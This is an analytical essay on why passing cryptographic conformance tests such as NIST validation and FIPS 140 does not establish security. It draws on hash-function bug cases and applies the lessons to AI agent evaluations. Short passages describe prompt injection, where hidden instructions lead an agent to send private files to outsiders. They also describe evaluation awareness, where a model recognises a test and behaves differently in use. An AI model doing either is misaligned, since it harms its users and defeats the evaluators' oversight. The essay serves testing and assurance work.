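# Passing Conformance Tests Versus Being Secure in Deployment: Cryptographic Software and AI Agents

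## Test suites, certificates and attackers: the basic terms

Cryptographic software encrypts data, checks digital signatures and agrees on secret keys. Most of it follows published standards so that products from different companies can read each other's data. Vendors and laboratories test it with a conformance suite, a fixed set of tests for whether an implementation does what a standard requires. In the United States and Canada, a product that passes the required tests can also receive an official certificate. Researchers have repeatedly found exploitable flaws in software that had passed these tests.

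A similar question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, email or a code shell. Developers measure agents with sets of scored tasks, and people may read a good score as evidence that the agent is safe. People want assurance from both kinds of test, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. Cryptographers have about fifty years of experience with how much assurance a passed test provides.

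### Kinds of test

The basic unit is the test vector, an input paired with the output that a correct implementation must give. Hards (2009), in *[patch] Add tests for NIST CAVP hash tests*, gives some short ones for hash functions, which turn a message of almost any length into a short digest of fixed length that serves as the message's fingerprint. For example, given the 48-bit message e47571e5022e, written in hexadecimal, the hash function SHA-1 must return 8ce051181f0ed5e9d0c498f6bc4caf448d20deb5. A known-answer test compares an implementation's output with a stored correct output, so here it would check that all forty digits match.

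A Monte Carlo test runs the implementation many times on pseudorandom data and feeds its outputs back in as inputs, so an error at any step will almost certainly make the final output wrong. *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha and Celi, 2020) describes a version for hash functions. The software joins its last three digests into a new message, hashes that, and reports the result after a thousand such steps. It runs this process a hundred times.

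An interoperability test checks that two implementations can complete a session or read each other's data. For example, it might check that one vendor's browser can load a page from another vendor's server. Two programs that share a mistake may well pass. A negative test checks that an implementation rejects invalid input, and is the only one of these tests in which rejection is always the correct result. For example, a signature check must fail if one letter of the signed contract has been changed.

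### The 1977 rule for DES devices

The US government adopted known-answer and Monte Carlo tests together, for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the National Bureau of Standards published in January 1977. DES encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds that shuffle the bits and pass them through eight lookup tables. Federal agencies could buy only devices that the Bureau had tested, and *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) set out the test procedure.

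It began with 291 fixed tests. The shuffling steps are linear, so their effect on any block follows from their effect on a small set of basis vectors, which are blocks with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Sixty-four such blocks are therefore enough to test the initial shuffle completely. The lookup tables are deliberately non-linear, so they can't be tested this way. The Bureau ran nearly 200 trials to find a small set of inputs that would use every table entry at least once, and arrived at 19. All 291 tests took less than five minutes.

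Gait printed the whole set in an appendix, so a manufacturer could in principle build a device that stored the 291 answers and gave wrong outputs for all other inputs. The Bureau therefore added a second stage to "verify that the device has not been designed just to pass the test set". An operator typed in a starting key and block. The device and the Bureau's own DES unit then ran four million more tests in parallel, each consisting of two encryptions and a decryption. The output of one test became the input of the next, and the key changed every 10,000 tests. The run could last eight hours.

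This is a good defence against memorised answers, since nobody can store the results of a chain without knowing where it starts. Gait also hoped it would give "some assurance" that no odd combination of inputs made the device hang, and would reveal any design error that output the key or the plaintext instead of the encrypted text. It is much weaker for those purposes, because DES has 2^120 combinations of key and block, and eight million encryptions sample almost none of them. The Bureau was careful about what it promised. It tested a single device from the production line and left quality control to the manufacturer. In its sample certificate, it stated that it had not tested reliability and gave no warranty.

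### From algorithm tests to a module certificate

The Bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it runs two programmes with the Canadian government. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), which dates from 1995, covers individual algorithms, such as a cipher or a hash function. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) covers whole modules. A module is the hardware or software that contains the algorithms, holds the keys and offers cryptographic services to other programs. Its algorithms must be validated before the module itself can be.

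Algorithm testing now runs over a network, using the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP), a common format for exchanging test data between a NIST server and a tester's computer. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* page, the tester first declares what the implementation supports, such as the message lengths that a hash function can take. The server then generates matching test vectors and sends the inputs. A small program on the tester's side, the test harness, passes the inputs to the implementation and returns the outputs to the server, which reports whether they are correct. Vendors can practise free of charge on a demonstration server. A certificate requires testing on the production server, which only accredited laboratories may use, according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*.

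Mouha and Celi list three limits of this arrangement.

- The testing is black-box. NIST sees outputs and never the code, even where the vendor has published the code and a reader might find bugs in it that no output had revealed.
- The tests cover only the capabilities that the vendor declares. An implementation may declare short messages and meet long ones every day. In 2020 the longest message in the hash tests had 65,535 bits, about eight kilobytes, and a flaw in Apple's hash functions lay well beyond that.
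- The inputs are mostly valid ones. The harness sits outside the programme's reach, so when something refuses a bad input, NIST can't easily tell whether the module did so or the harness. Signature schemes are an exception, because their tests include invalid signatures that the implementation must recognise.

The first two limits follow from the design, and NIST's account of the programme, updated in April 2026, still describes both. Mouha and Celi still consider the tests highly effective against many types of bug, because the test designers know how typical implementations work inside and where a change to the code tends to break something.

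Module validation requires much more. The governing standard is FIPS 140, now in its third version. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) summarises its requirements, including those for interfaces, operator authentication, physical security, key handling and the module's self-tests. The standard has four levels of increasing strictness. The vendor pays an independent accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends its results to the CMVP, whose reviewers raise comments, settle them with the laboratory and then issue the validation (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*). A validation is an official statement that a product passed the scheme's required tests. NIST describes the programme as validating "third-party assertions".

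The second stage can finish long after the first. According to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), version 1.26.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module had an algorithm certificate while version 1.0.0 was still in module review.

Vendors accept this because a lot of business depends on the certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require cryptography, and must treat data encrypted any other way as unprotected. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, more than 5,000 modules have been validated since the programme began, and over 1,000 of them are active. The page lists 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could choose modules validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, for new systems.

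The certificate identifies the vendor, the exact version of the module and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it. If the code changes, even to fix a security hole, the new version is not validated, although the original still is, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*. A certificate may also set conditions, such as requiring the module to run in its approved mode alongside another validated module on which it relies.

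Buyers also see two looser labels. A vendor may advertise that its product contains a validated module, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. "Compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard, without any validation.

FIPS 140-2, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), states explicitly that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and that a validated module does not guarantee the security of the system around it. The standard leaves it to the operator and the agency concerned to judge whether the protection is enough.

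### What an attacker may do

In a protocol, the order of messages matters as well as their content. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, opens each connection with a handshake. The client sends a hello listing the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and the server replies with a hello that selects from them. The server also sends its certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. This kind of certificate is unrelated to a NIST certificate. In the key exchange, each side sends the other a fresh public value, and both use the two values to compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The server signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Finally, each side sends a finished message, which is a checksum of the whole conversation so far, made with the new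 keys. It exposes any tampering with the earlier steps. Versions of TLS arrange these steps differently, but private data should flow only once the checks are complete.

An implementation's state machine decides which message may come next. An interoperability test exercises it with a partner that follows the protocol. An attacker may leave a message out, send it twice or send it early. Some TLS libraries have accepted such sequences.

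An attacker can also vary everything else a tester holds fixed, including by sending input far outside the range that the vendor declared. Where the source code is public, an attacker can read it and look for the branch that random inputs almost never reach. Mouha and Celi point to faults in modular arithmetic and in checks for prime numbers, which random testing rarely reveals and which have allowed the recovery of all or part of a secret key. If a hash function goes wrong on one input in four billion, the hundred thousand hashes of NIST's Monte Carlo test would have roughly one chance in 40,000 of meeting the fault, even if they fell evenly over all inputs, whereas an attacker who has found the fault in the code needs only one input to trigger it.

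Attackers can also measure what no test vector records, such as the time an operation takes, or attack the application that calls the module instead of the module itself. They can try repeatedly, and an adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing how the system responds, whereas a conformance suite does not choose each test based on the previous result. Attackers are limited too, because attacks take money and effort, and the stated aim of FIPS 140-2 was to make any attack cost more than it could earn.

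### The corresponding terms for AI agents

An eval suite is a set of tasks and scoring rules for measuring an AI system's abilities or safety. One might consist of a hundred office chores in a mock inbox, with a program that checks whether the agent finished each chore and whether it did anything forbidden in the process. It resembles a conformance suite, but usually no standard defines the correct results. SHA-1 has exactly one correct digest for each message, but a request like "deal with my email" has many acceptable outcomes and many bad ones, and the people who write the suite must decide which are which.

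Agents also read material written by strangers, such as web pages, messages and shared documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material to make the agent act against its user or operator. A typical aim is to have the agent send private files to an outsider.

Researchers usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. The two can differ widely. If attackers make ten attempts at each of a hundred scenarios, and fifty attempts succeed across forty of those scenarios, the attack success rate is 5% by attempts and 40% by scenarios.

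## What a passed test can and cannot establish

A conformance suite usually tests a tiny share of the inputs that the software may later receive. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing every input to a simple circuit, one that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, would have taken more than 10,000 years. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds.

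The circuit would therefore perform almost none of the multiplications it was built for in its lifetime. Its users still needed all of them to be correct, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would use. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can only test a sample, which may miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

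His remedy was to look inside the mechanism and to write programs whose structure people can reason about. The 1977 DES tests relied on the same idea, because the Bureau's staff chose the fixed inputs from what they knew of the cipher's structure.

Computer scientists disagreed about this at the time. Martyn, in *CbyC and unit testing*, quotes Tony Hoare telling a NATO conference in 1969 that one could readily prove the futility of exhaustive testing, and even of testing by sampling. Alan Perlis replied that a number of well-studied test cases would settle the matter, and that the problem was to find the right ones. Dijkstra's sentence is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input of a function that has only a few, and that a pass rules out a bug on the input tried.

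### The value of a clean run

If a tester picks inputs at random, a clean run puts a number on how often the software might still fail. Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently, in the same proportions as in real use, and the software fails on a share p of such inputs. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

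(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.003, or three failures per thousand inputs. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be less than 5%. This is a weaker claim than saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.003. That probability would also depend on what the tester believed before the tests.

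*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

The limit shrinks slowly, so a tester needs three million clean tests to show that software fails on fewer than one input in a million. In 1993 two pairs of researchers asked what this meant for aircraft and other systems whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from a common requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Even a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

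Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims much more after a short test is relying mainly on what they believed before the test, and would have to justify that belief in some other way.

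Finding and fixing bugs improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

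All these figures hold only if the test inputs resemble those in real use and the tester can recognise a wrong output. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that results from one environment do not carry over to another. Computers have since become much faster, which makes very long tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that the doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test harness and the expected answers are correct.

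### When an attacker picks the input

Suppose a program fails on one in 2^64 random inputs, or about one in 18 billion billion. A thousand random tests have roughly a 5 in 10^17 chance of triggering the flaw. At a billion tests a second, finding it would take 585 years on average.

The 3/n bound correctly puts the failure rate on random inputs below 0.003 here, and the true rate is far lower. But an attacker who has found the flaw can choose inputs that trigger it every time, as with the one-in-four-billion hash fault described earlier. More random testing could lower the bound a millionfold without changing the attacker's chance of success.

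Some flaws in cryptographic software appear only on very rare inputs. The software works with numbers hundreds of digits long, so it splits them into pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as people do in long addition. Some carries happen only for very unusual combinations of digits. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* describes an error in handling one of these rare carries, which stayed for ten years in the squaring routine of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A random input triggered the error with probability 2^−64 on the affected 32-bit machines and 2^−128 on 64-bit machines.

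Such a rare fault can be disastrous in cryptography, though it would hardly matter in most programs. With RSA, a common public-key scheme, decrypting on a computer that multiplies even one pair of numbers wrongly can reveal the whole secret key. Dijkstra's multiplier could have had such a fault throughout its working life without anyone noticing.

Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, from programming Satan's computer, where an intelligent opponent makes them go wrong at the worst possible moment. The 3/n bound applies only to accidental failures.

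### Repeated attempts

Most cryptographic routines always return the same output for the same input, but a language model's output is usually partly random. An AI agent may therefore resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli use the same formula for a program that receives a series of inputs.

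If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 10 attempts and 95% for 300.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to attack an agent and all of them fail. The 3/n bound puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3% per attempt. If the true rate is at that limit, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test run therefore gives little assurance when attackers can try as often as the testers did.

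The answer changes greatly if the attempts are not independent. The table shows three ways that 1% of attempts could succeed on average. In the table, a scenario is one task with one attack planted in it.

| How the 1% arises | Chance that 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario include a success |
|---|---|
| Every scenario gives way 1% of the time, independently | 63% |
| One scenario in ten gives way 10% of the time, the others never | 10% |
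| One scenario in a hundred always gives way, the others never | 1% |

In the last of these cases, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same attempt but gains a lot by moving between scenarios, because one of them always works. Adaptive attackers can also raise their chances as they go. If an attacker learns enough from the first ten refusals to go from a 1% to a 2% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds rises from 63% to 85%. If we know only that each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance could be anything from 1% to 100%.

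Engineers have wrongly assumed that backups fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in 100.

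Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. I expect safeguards on an AI agent to fail together too if they are built in similar ways. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the combination look much safer than it is.

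### Why security claims are hard to test

Reliability engineers can estimate a failure rate from what they observe. Security is harder to establish because a secure system is one where certain things never happen, and no period of observation can show that. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the asymmetry that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, while years without an incident may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet.

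Some claims about security are testable. Herley argues that a successful attack can refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure or that some measure is necessary. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, yet this doesn't refute the claim that an attacker will eventually guess it, and neither would any number of further years. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add defences, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one.

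A certification scheme, roughly speaking, replaces "secure" with a list of goals that a laboratory can check. Herley accepts that this makes part of the problem testable, since anyone can find out whether a product meets the goals. The claim that meeting them prevents harm is separate, and an attacker can refute it by doing something the list left out. It is sensible to add the new attack to the list afterwards, but anyone who does so concedes that meeting the list was never the real aim.

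### Two kinds of failure

Software that has passed its tests can be insecure in two ways. It may violate the standard on an input the tests don't cover, or it may follow the standard exactly and still be insecure.

DES is an example of a standard that became insecure. Since the late 1990s, purpose-built machines have been able to try all its 56-bit keys within days. Every device that passed the Bureau's tests had this weakness. A device with a longer key would have been safer but would have failed the tests, because it would not have been computing DES.

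More tests, or better-chosen ones, can catch software that departs from its standard, but they don't help when the standard itself is flawed and someone has to change it.

The same division applies to mathematical proofs, even though they cover every input and so avoid the sampling problem. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, discusses seL4, the small core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, including one that it kept data confidential under a stated policy. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in running time, appeared about four years later. The proof's definition of confidentiality left out such differences. Böhme argues that designers can't list every property they will need in advance, and that an attacker can defeat the purpose of a definition while the software still satisfies it. Littlewood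 and Strigini had made the related point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ.

### Seven gaps between passing and being secure

The two kinds of failure can be divided further, according to what the test missed.

1. Valid input never tried. The software goes wrong on an input that the standard allows but the suite leaves out. Apple's hash functions, which the next section covers, failed on messages far longer than any in the official tests.
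2. Invalid input or order never tried. The suite sends well-formed messages in the expected order, and the software mishandles something else. Several TLS libraries, the subject of a later section, accepted handshake messages in the wrong order.
3. Property not visible in outputs. The outputs that the test compares are all correct, and the weakness lies in something it does not record, such as running time. Böhme gives an everyday example from Android phones. Google's Markup tool, released in 2018, cropped pictures correctly on screen but left the removed part in the file, and researchers discovered this only in 2023.
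4. Wrong expected answer. The stored output or the scoring program is itself mistaken, so faulty work passes or good work fails. This has happened with several AI benchmarks, which come up later alongside models that recognise tests.
5. Deployed system differs from the tested one. The result belongs to one version in one setting, and people use another. A vendor that patches a validated module, for example, ships code that the certificate does not cover.
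6. System fitted to or recognising the test. The Bureau worried about a DES device that stored the 291 published answers. With AI models the concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.
7. Flawed standard. The software does what the standard requires, and that is not enough. The short DES key belongs here.

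A single flaw can involve more than one gap. In the seL4 case, the definition was too narrow and the relevant property was not visible in ordinary outputs. Such a property can lead to either kind of failure, depending on whether the standard requires it.

### What a pass does establish

If the stored answers are right, a passed known-answer test establishes that one version of the software, on one machine, gave the right output for the tested inputs. Even this limited evidence is useful for cryptographic software. A handful of test vectors will catch most mistakes in the main path of a cipher or hash function, because those mistakes make nearly every output wrong.

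Tests are also good at keeping old bugs from coming back. When developers fix a bug, they can store the input that triggered it and run it again after every later change, a practice called regression testing. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* expresses doubts about conventional tests but calls them vital for regression testing and basic correctness. Once a flaw is known, a single stored test vector is enough to detect it if it returns, even if random testing would take centuries to find it.

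Böhme proposes a method built on this, in which researchers look for evidence against a system's security, repair both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, and then repeat the search. He argues that each round can improve a defence, but that a good benchmark result can't show once and for all that it works.

A stored test vector protects only against the bug that it triggers. Fixing that bug may introduce a new one elsewhere, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. With an AI agent, even the old bug is harder to rule out. If an attack that once worked still succeeds 1% of the time, a single repeat of the test has a 99% chance of passing, and developers would need about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed again.

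## Hash functions that passed the official test vectors

NIST's standards define a hash function's output for a complete message, but a program often receives a message a piece at a time, for example while downloading a large file. Most cryptographic libraries therefore also let a program hash a message in pieces, with one call to start, an update call for each piece, and a final call that returns the digest. The function processes the message in fixed-size blocks, such as 64 bytes. If a piece ends partway through a block, the function keeps the leftover bytes in a buffer until the next piece arrives.

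This bookkeeping takes only a few lines of code and involves no cryptography. Programmers still got it wrong in the code for BLAKE (a finalist in a NIST competition), in the cryptographic library used in Apple's phones and computers, and in the code that SHA-3's designers released. Neither of the tests that exposed the first two flaws would have found the third.

### Bugs in the SHA-3 competition

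In 2007, after cryptographers had found an attack on SHA-1, NIST announced a public competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, and received 64 entries. Each team had to supply a reference implementation in C, along with test vectors generated with a program from NIST. Other programmers could use these vectors to check that their own versions agreed with the team's. The vectors were less useful for checking the reference implementation itself, because a new algorithm has no independent version to compare against.

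Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, tested implementations from the competition again, this time without stored answers. They compared each implementation's outputs with each other to check properties that any hash function should have. Changing one bit of the message should change the digest. Bits beyond the end of the message should not affect the digest, so when a 13-bit message sits in two bytes, the three spare bits must make no difference. A message must also have the same digest whether the program passes it whole or in pieces. There are a great many ways to split a message, so the researchers used combinatorial methods to reduce the number of tests by several orders of magnitude without detecting fewer faults.

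Of the 86 reference implementations, 41 had bugs. *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) breaks the results down by round: 24 of the 51 first-round candidates failed, then 5 of 14 in the second round and 2 of the 5 finalists. The share of faulty implementations fell little as NIST narrowed the field, though five finalists are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The bug in BLAKE was particularly serious, and it was in every implementation its designers submitted. If a program passed in less than one 64-byte block of data and then exactly one block, the code dropped the first piece. Anyone could change that piece without changing the digest, so a signature on the original message would also be valid for the altered one. The bug dated from 2008, and the BLAKE team corrected it on its website in 2015.

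The competition's test vectors could not expose this bug because the code gave the right digest for any message passed whole. Comparing the submitted implementations didn't help either, since they all shared the mistake. This is an example of the first gap, a valid input never tried, because the tests did not divide a message in the way that triggered the bug. NIST chose Keccak as SHA-3 in 2012, so BLAKE never became a candidate for validation.

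### Apple's CoreCrypto

Apple's CoreCrypto library supplies the basic cryptography for iPhones, iPads and Macs. In 2020 Mouha and Celi reported that 11 of its 12 hash functions went into an infinite loop on messages of about 4 GiB or more. Every version of CoreCrypto that then held a FIPS 140-2 validation had the flaw, and the library was part of 20 validated modules.

The eleven functions share a routine that counts the bytes still to process. On each pass, it rounds the count down to a whole number of blocks, processes those blocks and subtracts their bytes from the count. The count is a 64-bit number, but the code rounded it with a constant written for 32-bit numbers, which set the upper half of the result to zero. For a message of 4,294,967,296 bytes, one more than the largest 32-bit number, the lower half of the count is all zeros, so the routine subtracted zero and looped forever. The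 same code would have been correct on a 32-bit computer. The twelfth function, MD2, has separate code and did not loop.

The flaw allowed denial of service but not forged digests. An attacker could tie up a processor by getting it to hash a very long message. The attacker did not need a valid signature, since software has to hash a signed message before it can check the signature. Apple announced a fix in October 2019, five months after the researchers notified it. A key-derivation function in the same library rejected such long inputs, and a comment in its source code explained why, so at least one programmer had known of the limit. Most of the other code that called the routine had no such check.

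This is another example of the first gap. A 4 GiB message is about 500,000 times as long as the longest message in the official tests at the time. NIST's manual for the hash tests acknowledged that the standard allows far longer messages, but called the short ones "adequate for detecting algorithmic and implementation errors".

The SHA-3 competition's test vectors had already included a 1 GiB message, to check that implementations could handle more than 2^32 bits, but NIST had not carried it over to the validation programme. Even testing with that message would not have revealed Apple's flaw, which began at 4 GiB. Software had also failed at the 2^32-bit boundary before. Mozilla's *SHA-512 hashes are incorrect for files of 512MB or larger* concerns NSS, the cryptographic library used in Firefox. On Windows, NSS gave wrong SHA-512 digests for files of 512 MB (2^32 bits) or more, but correct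 ones for a file one byte shorter.

### The Large Data Test

Mouha and Celi proposed adding a Large Data Test to the validation programme. Sending several gigabytes to every tester would be impractical, so the server sends a short pattern and a total length. The test harness repeats the pattern until the message reaches that length, hashes it and returns the digest.

The test soon exposed faults in other libraries. Lang (2022), in *fips*, reported one in libgcrypt, the library behind the GnuPG encryption program. Libgcrypt gave the right SHA3-256 digest for a message one byte short of 4 GiB but a wrong one for a message of exactly 4 GiB. Passing the same 4 GiB message in pieces produced the correct digest. According to GnuPG's *sha3* (2022), the code treated a 64-bit length as a 32-bit one. The developers added a 6 GiB message to their tests.

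A laboratory found a similar fault in NSS while testing Amazon's package of it for FIPS 140-3 validation. *SHA fails with Large Data Tests*, by samueloph, reports that the length wrapped around and two different inputs received the same digest. The fault affected only programs that called an internal part of NSS directly, because the usual public functions accept only 32-bit lengths. The validation scheme worked as intended in this case, and the developers fixed the fault.

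### The SHA-3 designers' own code

*A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms* (Mouha and Celi, 2023) describes a flaw in the code that Keccak's designers published. The flaw dates from January 2011, when the team changed one variable from 64 bits to 32 in its final-round submission. Python and PHP had both adopted the code. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2022-37454 in August 2022, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for Apple's flaw.

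Triggering the bug takes a particular sequence of calls. Suppose a program has already passed in a few bytes, which are waiting in the buffer, and the next piece is just under 4 GiB long. The code added the two lengths to check whether the data would fit in one block, but it used 32-bit addition, in which a sum above 4,294,967,295 starts again from zero. The sum was therefore smaller than a block, so the code wrote the entire piece into a space meant for a single block and altered gigabytes of memory beyond it. A slightly longer piece caused an endless loop instead, as in CoreCrypto.

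Overwriting memory is much more dangerous than looping. Mouha and Celi showed that an attacker could construct a message with any chosen digest, and could run code on a victim's computer by getting it to hash a file. When they demonstrated running code, they assumed that two common protections were off, though they thought more advanced techniques could bypass both. The SHA-3 standard and OpenSSL's separate implementation are unaffected.

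Neither of the earlier tests could find this bug. The 2018 tests split messages into pieces but found no bugs in Keccak, evidently because the pieces were too short. The Large Data Test uses a long enough message but passes it in a single call, so the buffer is empty and the sum stays within the limit. To find the bug, a tester needs a message that is both very long and split. libgcrypt had the opposite fault, giving the wrong hash when the message was passed in one call and the right hash when it was split, so a library that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

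Ordinary software produces this sequence. To check a signature made with Ed448, a NIST-approved scheme, an implementation may hash some short values first and then the message. A program can therefore trigger the flaw without splitting the input itself, by making one call to check the signature on a very long message, even if the signature is invalid.

Mouha and Celi identify no validated module that contained this code, so the case is weaker evidence about validation than the CoreCrypto case. It shows that a flaw survived the competition's tests and more than eleven years of public use. NIST's algorithm tests would not have exposed the flaw either, because they passed each message to the hash function in a single update call, which is another example of the first gap.

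To close this gap, the researchers proposed the Init-Update-Final Test, named after the three kinds of call. The server sends a list of pieces, one of which can be very large, and the harness passes them to the hash function in order, then retrieves the digest. Their sample test, a single byte followed by a piece just under 4 GiB, crashes the vulnerable code.

### Finding the flaw without test vectors

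Mouha found the flaw with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool that runs a program with unknowns in place of particular values. Whenever the program branches on an unknown, KLEE follows both branches and records the condition that leads to each. A solver then looks for values that would make the program fail.

Mouha used KLEE to check whether two update calls, of lengths a and b, leave the hash function in the same state as one call of length a + b. If this holds for any two pieces of a message, it holds for any number of them, because they can be merged one pair at a time. Mouha removed the message contents and the cryptography from the code and had KLEE compare only the counters. The table gives the running times that Mouha reports for the five SHA-3 finalists, the Keccak team's later SHA-3 code and CoreCrypto.

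| Implementation | Time to find a bug | Time to prove the counters consistent, after any repair |
|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | 5 seconds | 11 minutes 59 seconds |
| Grøstl | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| JH | none found | 50 seconds |
| Keccak, final round | 1 second | 39 seconds (128-byte blocks only) |
| Skein | none found | 34 seconds |
| SHA-3 code from the Keccak team | 1 second | 20 seconds (128-byte blocks only) |
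| CoreCrypto | 1 second | 2 minutes 41 seconds |

The Grøstl bug was previously unknown, though it had been in the submitted code since 2008. With one common compiler, the code gave two different messages the same digest. Mouha found no product that the bug affected.

These results are impressive for a few seconds of computing, but the proofs cover only the bookkeeping in the update call. They leave out the cryptography and the calls that start and finish a hash. Mouha had to rewrite parts of BLAKE and Grøstl before KLEE would finish. For Keccak, KLEE finished only when the block size was a power of two, so the proof for the repaired SHA-3 code applies to a block size that no standardised SHA-3 function uses. Those functions use blocks of 72, 104, 136, 144 or 168 bytes. These limits matter less for finding bugs, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the original code on the input that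 KLEE produces.

### What NIST requires now

NIST requires neither of the new tests. It introduced the Large Data Test as an optional feature, and the test is still optional. *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) lists the tests for the SHA-3 family as of April 2026 and makes the Large Data Test available "by special request", with messages of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GiB. The October 2026 document for the older functions, *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026), also makes it optional. The ordinary tests still stop at 65,536 bits.

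Neither document includes the Init-Update-Final Test. Both require the harness to pass a large message in a single update call when the module offers that interface. A SHA-3 module with the 2011 flaw could therefore pass all the hash tests, including the optional one.

The programme can't have overlooked the problem, since Celi edits both documents and co-wrote both proposals. NIST also keeps adding difficult cases. According to NIST's *Releases* (2025), the October 2025 update to its test server added SHA-3 messages whose length makes the few bits appended at the end spill over into a new block. There is a reasonable objection to testing every product with a 4 GiB message, because a smart card may not have the memory for one and may never need to hash one. But almost any device could run a test that splits short messages, and such a test would have caught the BLAKE bug, though not the one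 in Keccak.

Part of the difficulty is that NIST derives its tests from its standards, and the hash standards do not mention update calls. NIST has decided to add "streaming" specifications for use when the complete input is not available at the start. These are for SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, two members of the SHA-3 family that produce output of any requested length.

### What case reports can and cannot show

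The CoreCrypto case is enough to prove that software can pass validation tests and still contain a flaw, but case reports can't show how often this happens. Researchers seldom report the libraries they examined and found sound. Large, open and widely used libraries also attract more scrutiny than the proprietary code in a network card, so the published cases may not be typical.

Mouha and colleagues tested every reference implementation available to them, so 41 in 86 is a true failure rate. But these were unvalidated prototypes of new designs. The rate is also a minimum, because the 2018 tests missed the faults in Keccak and Grøstl that KLEE later found.

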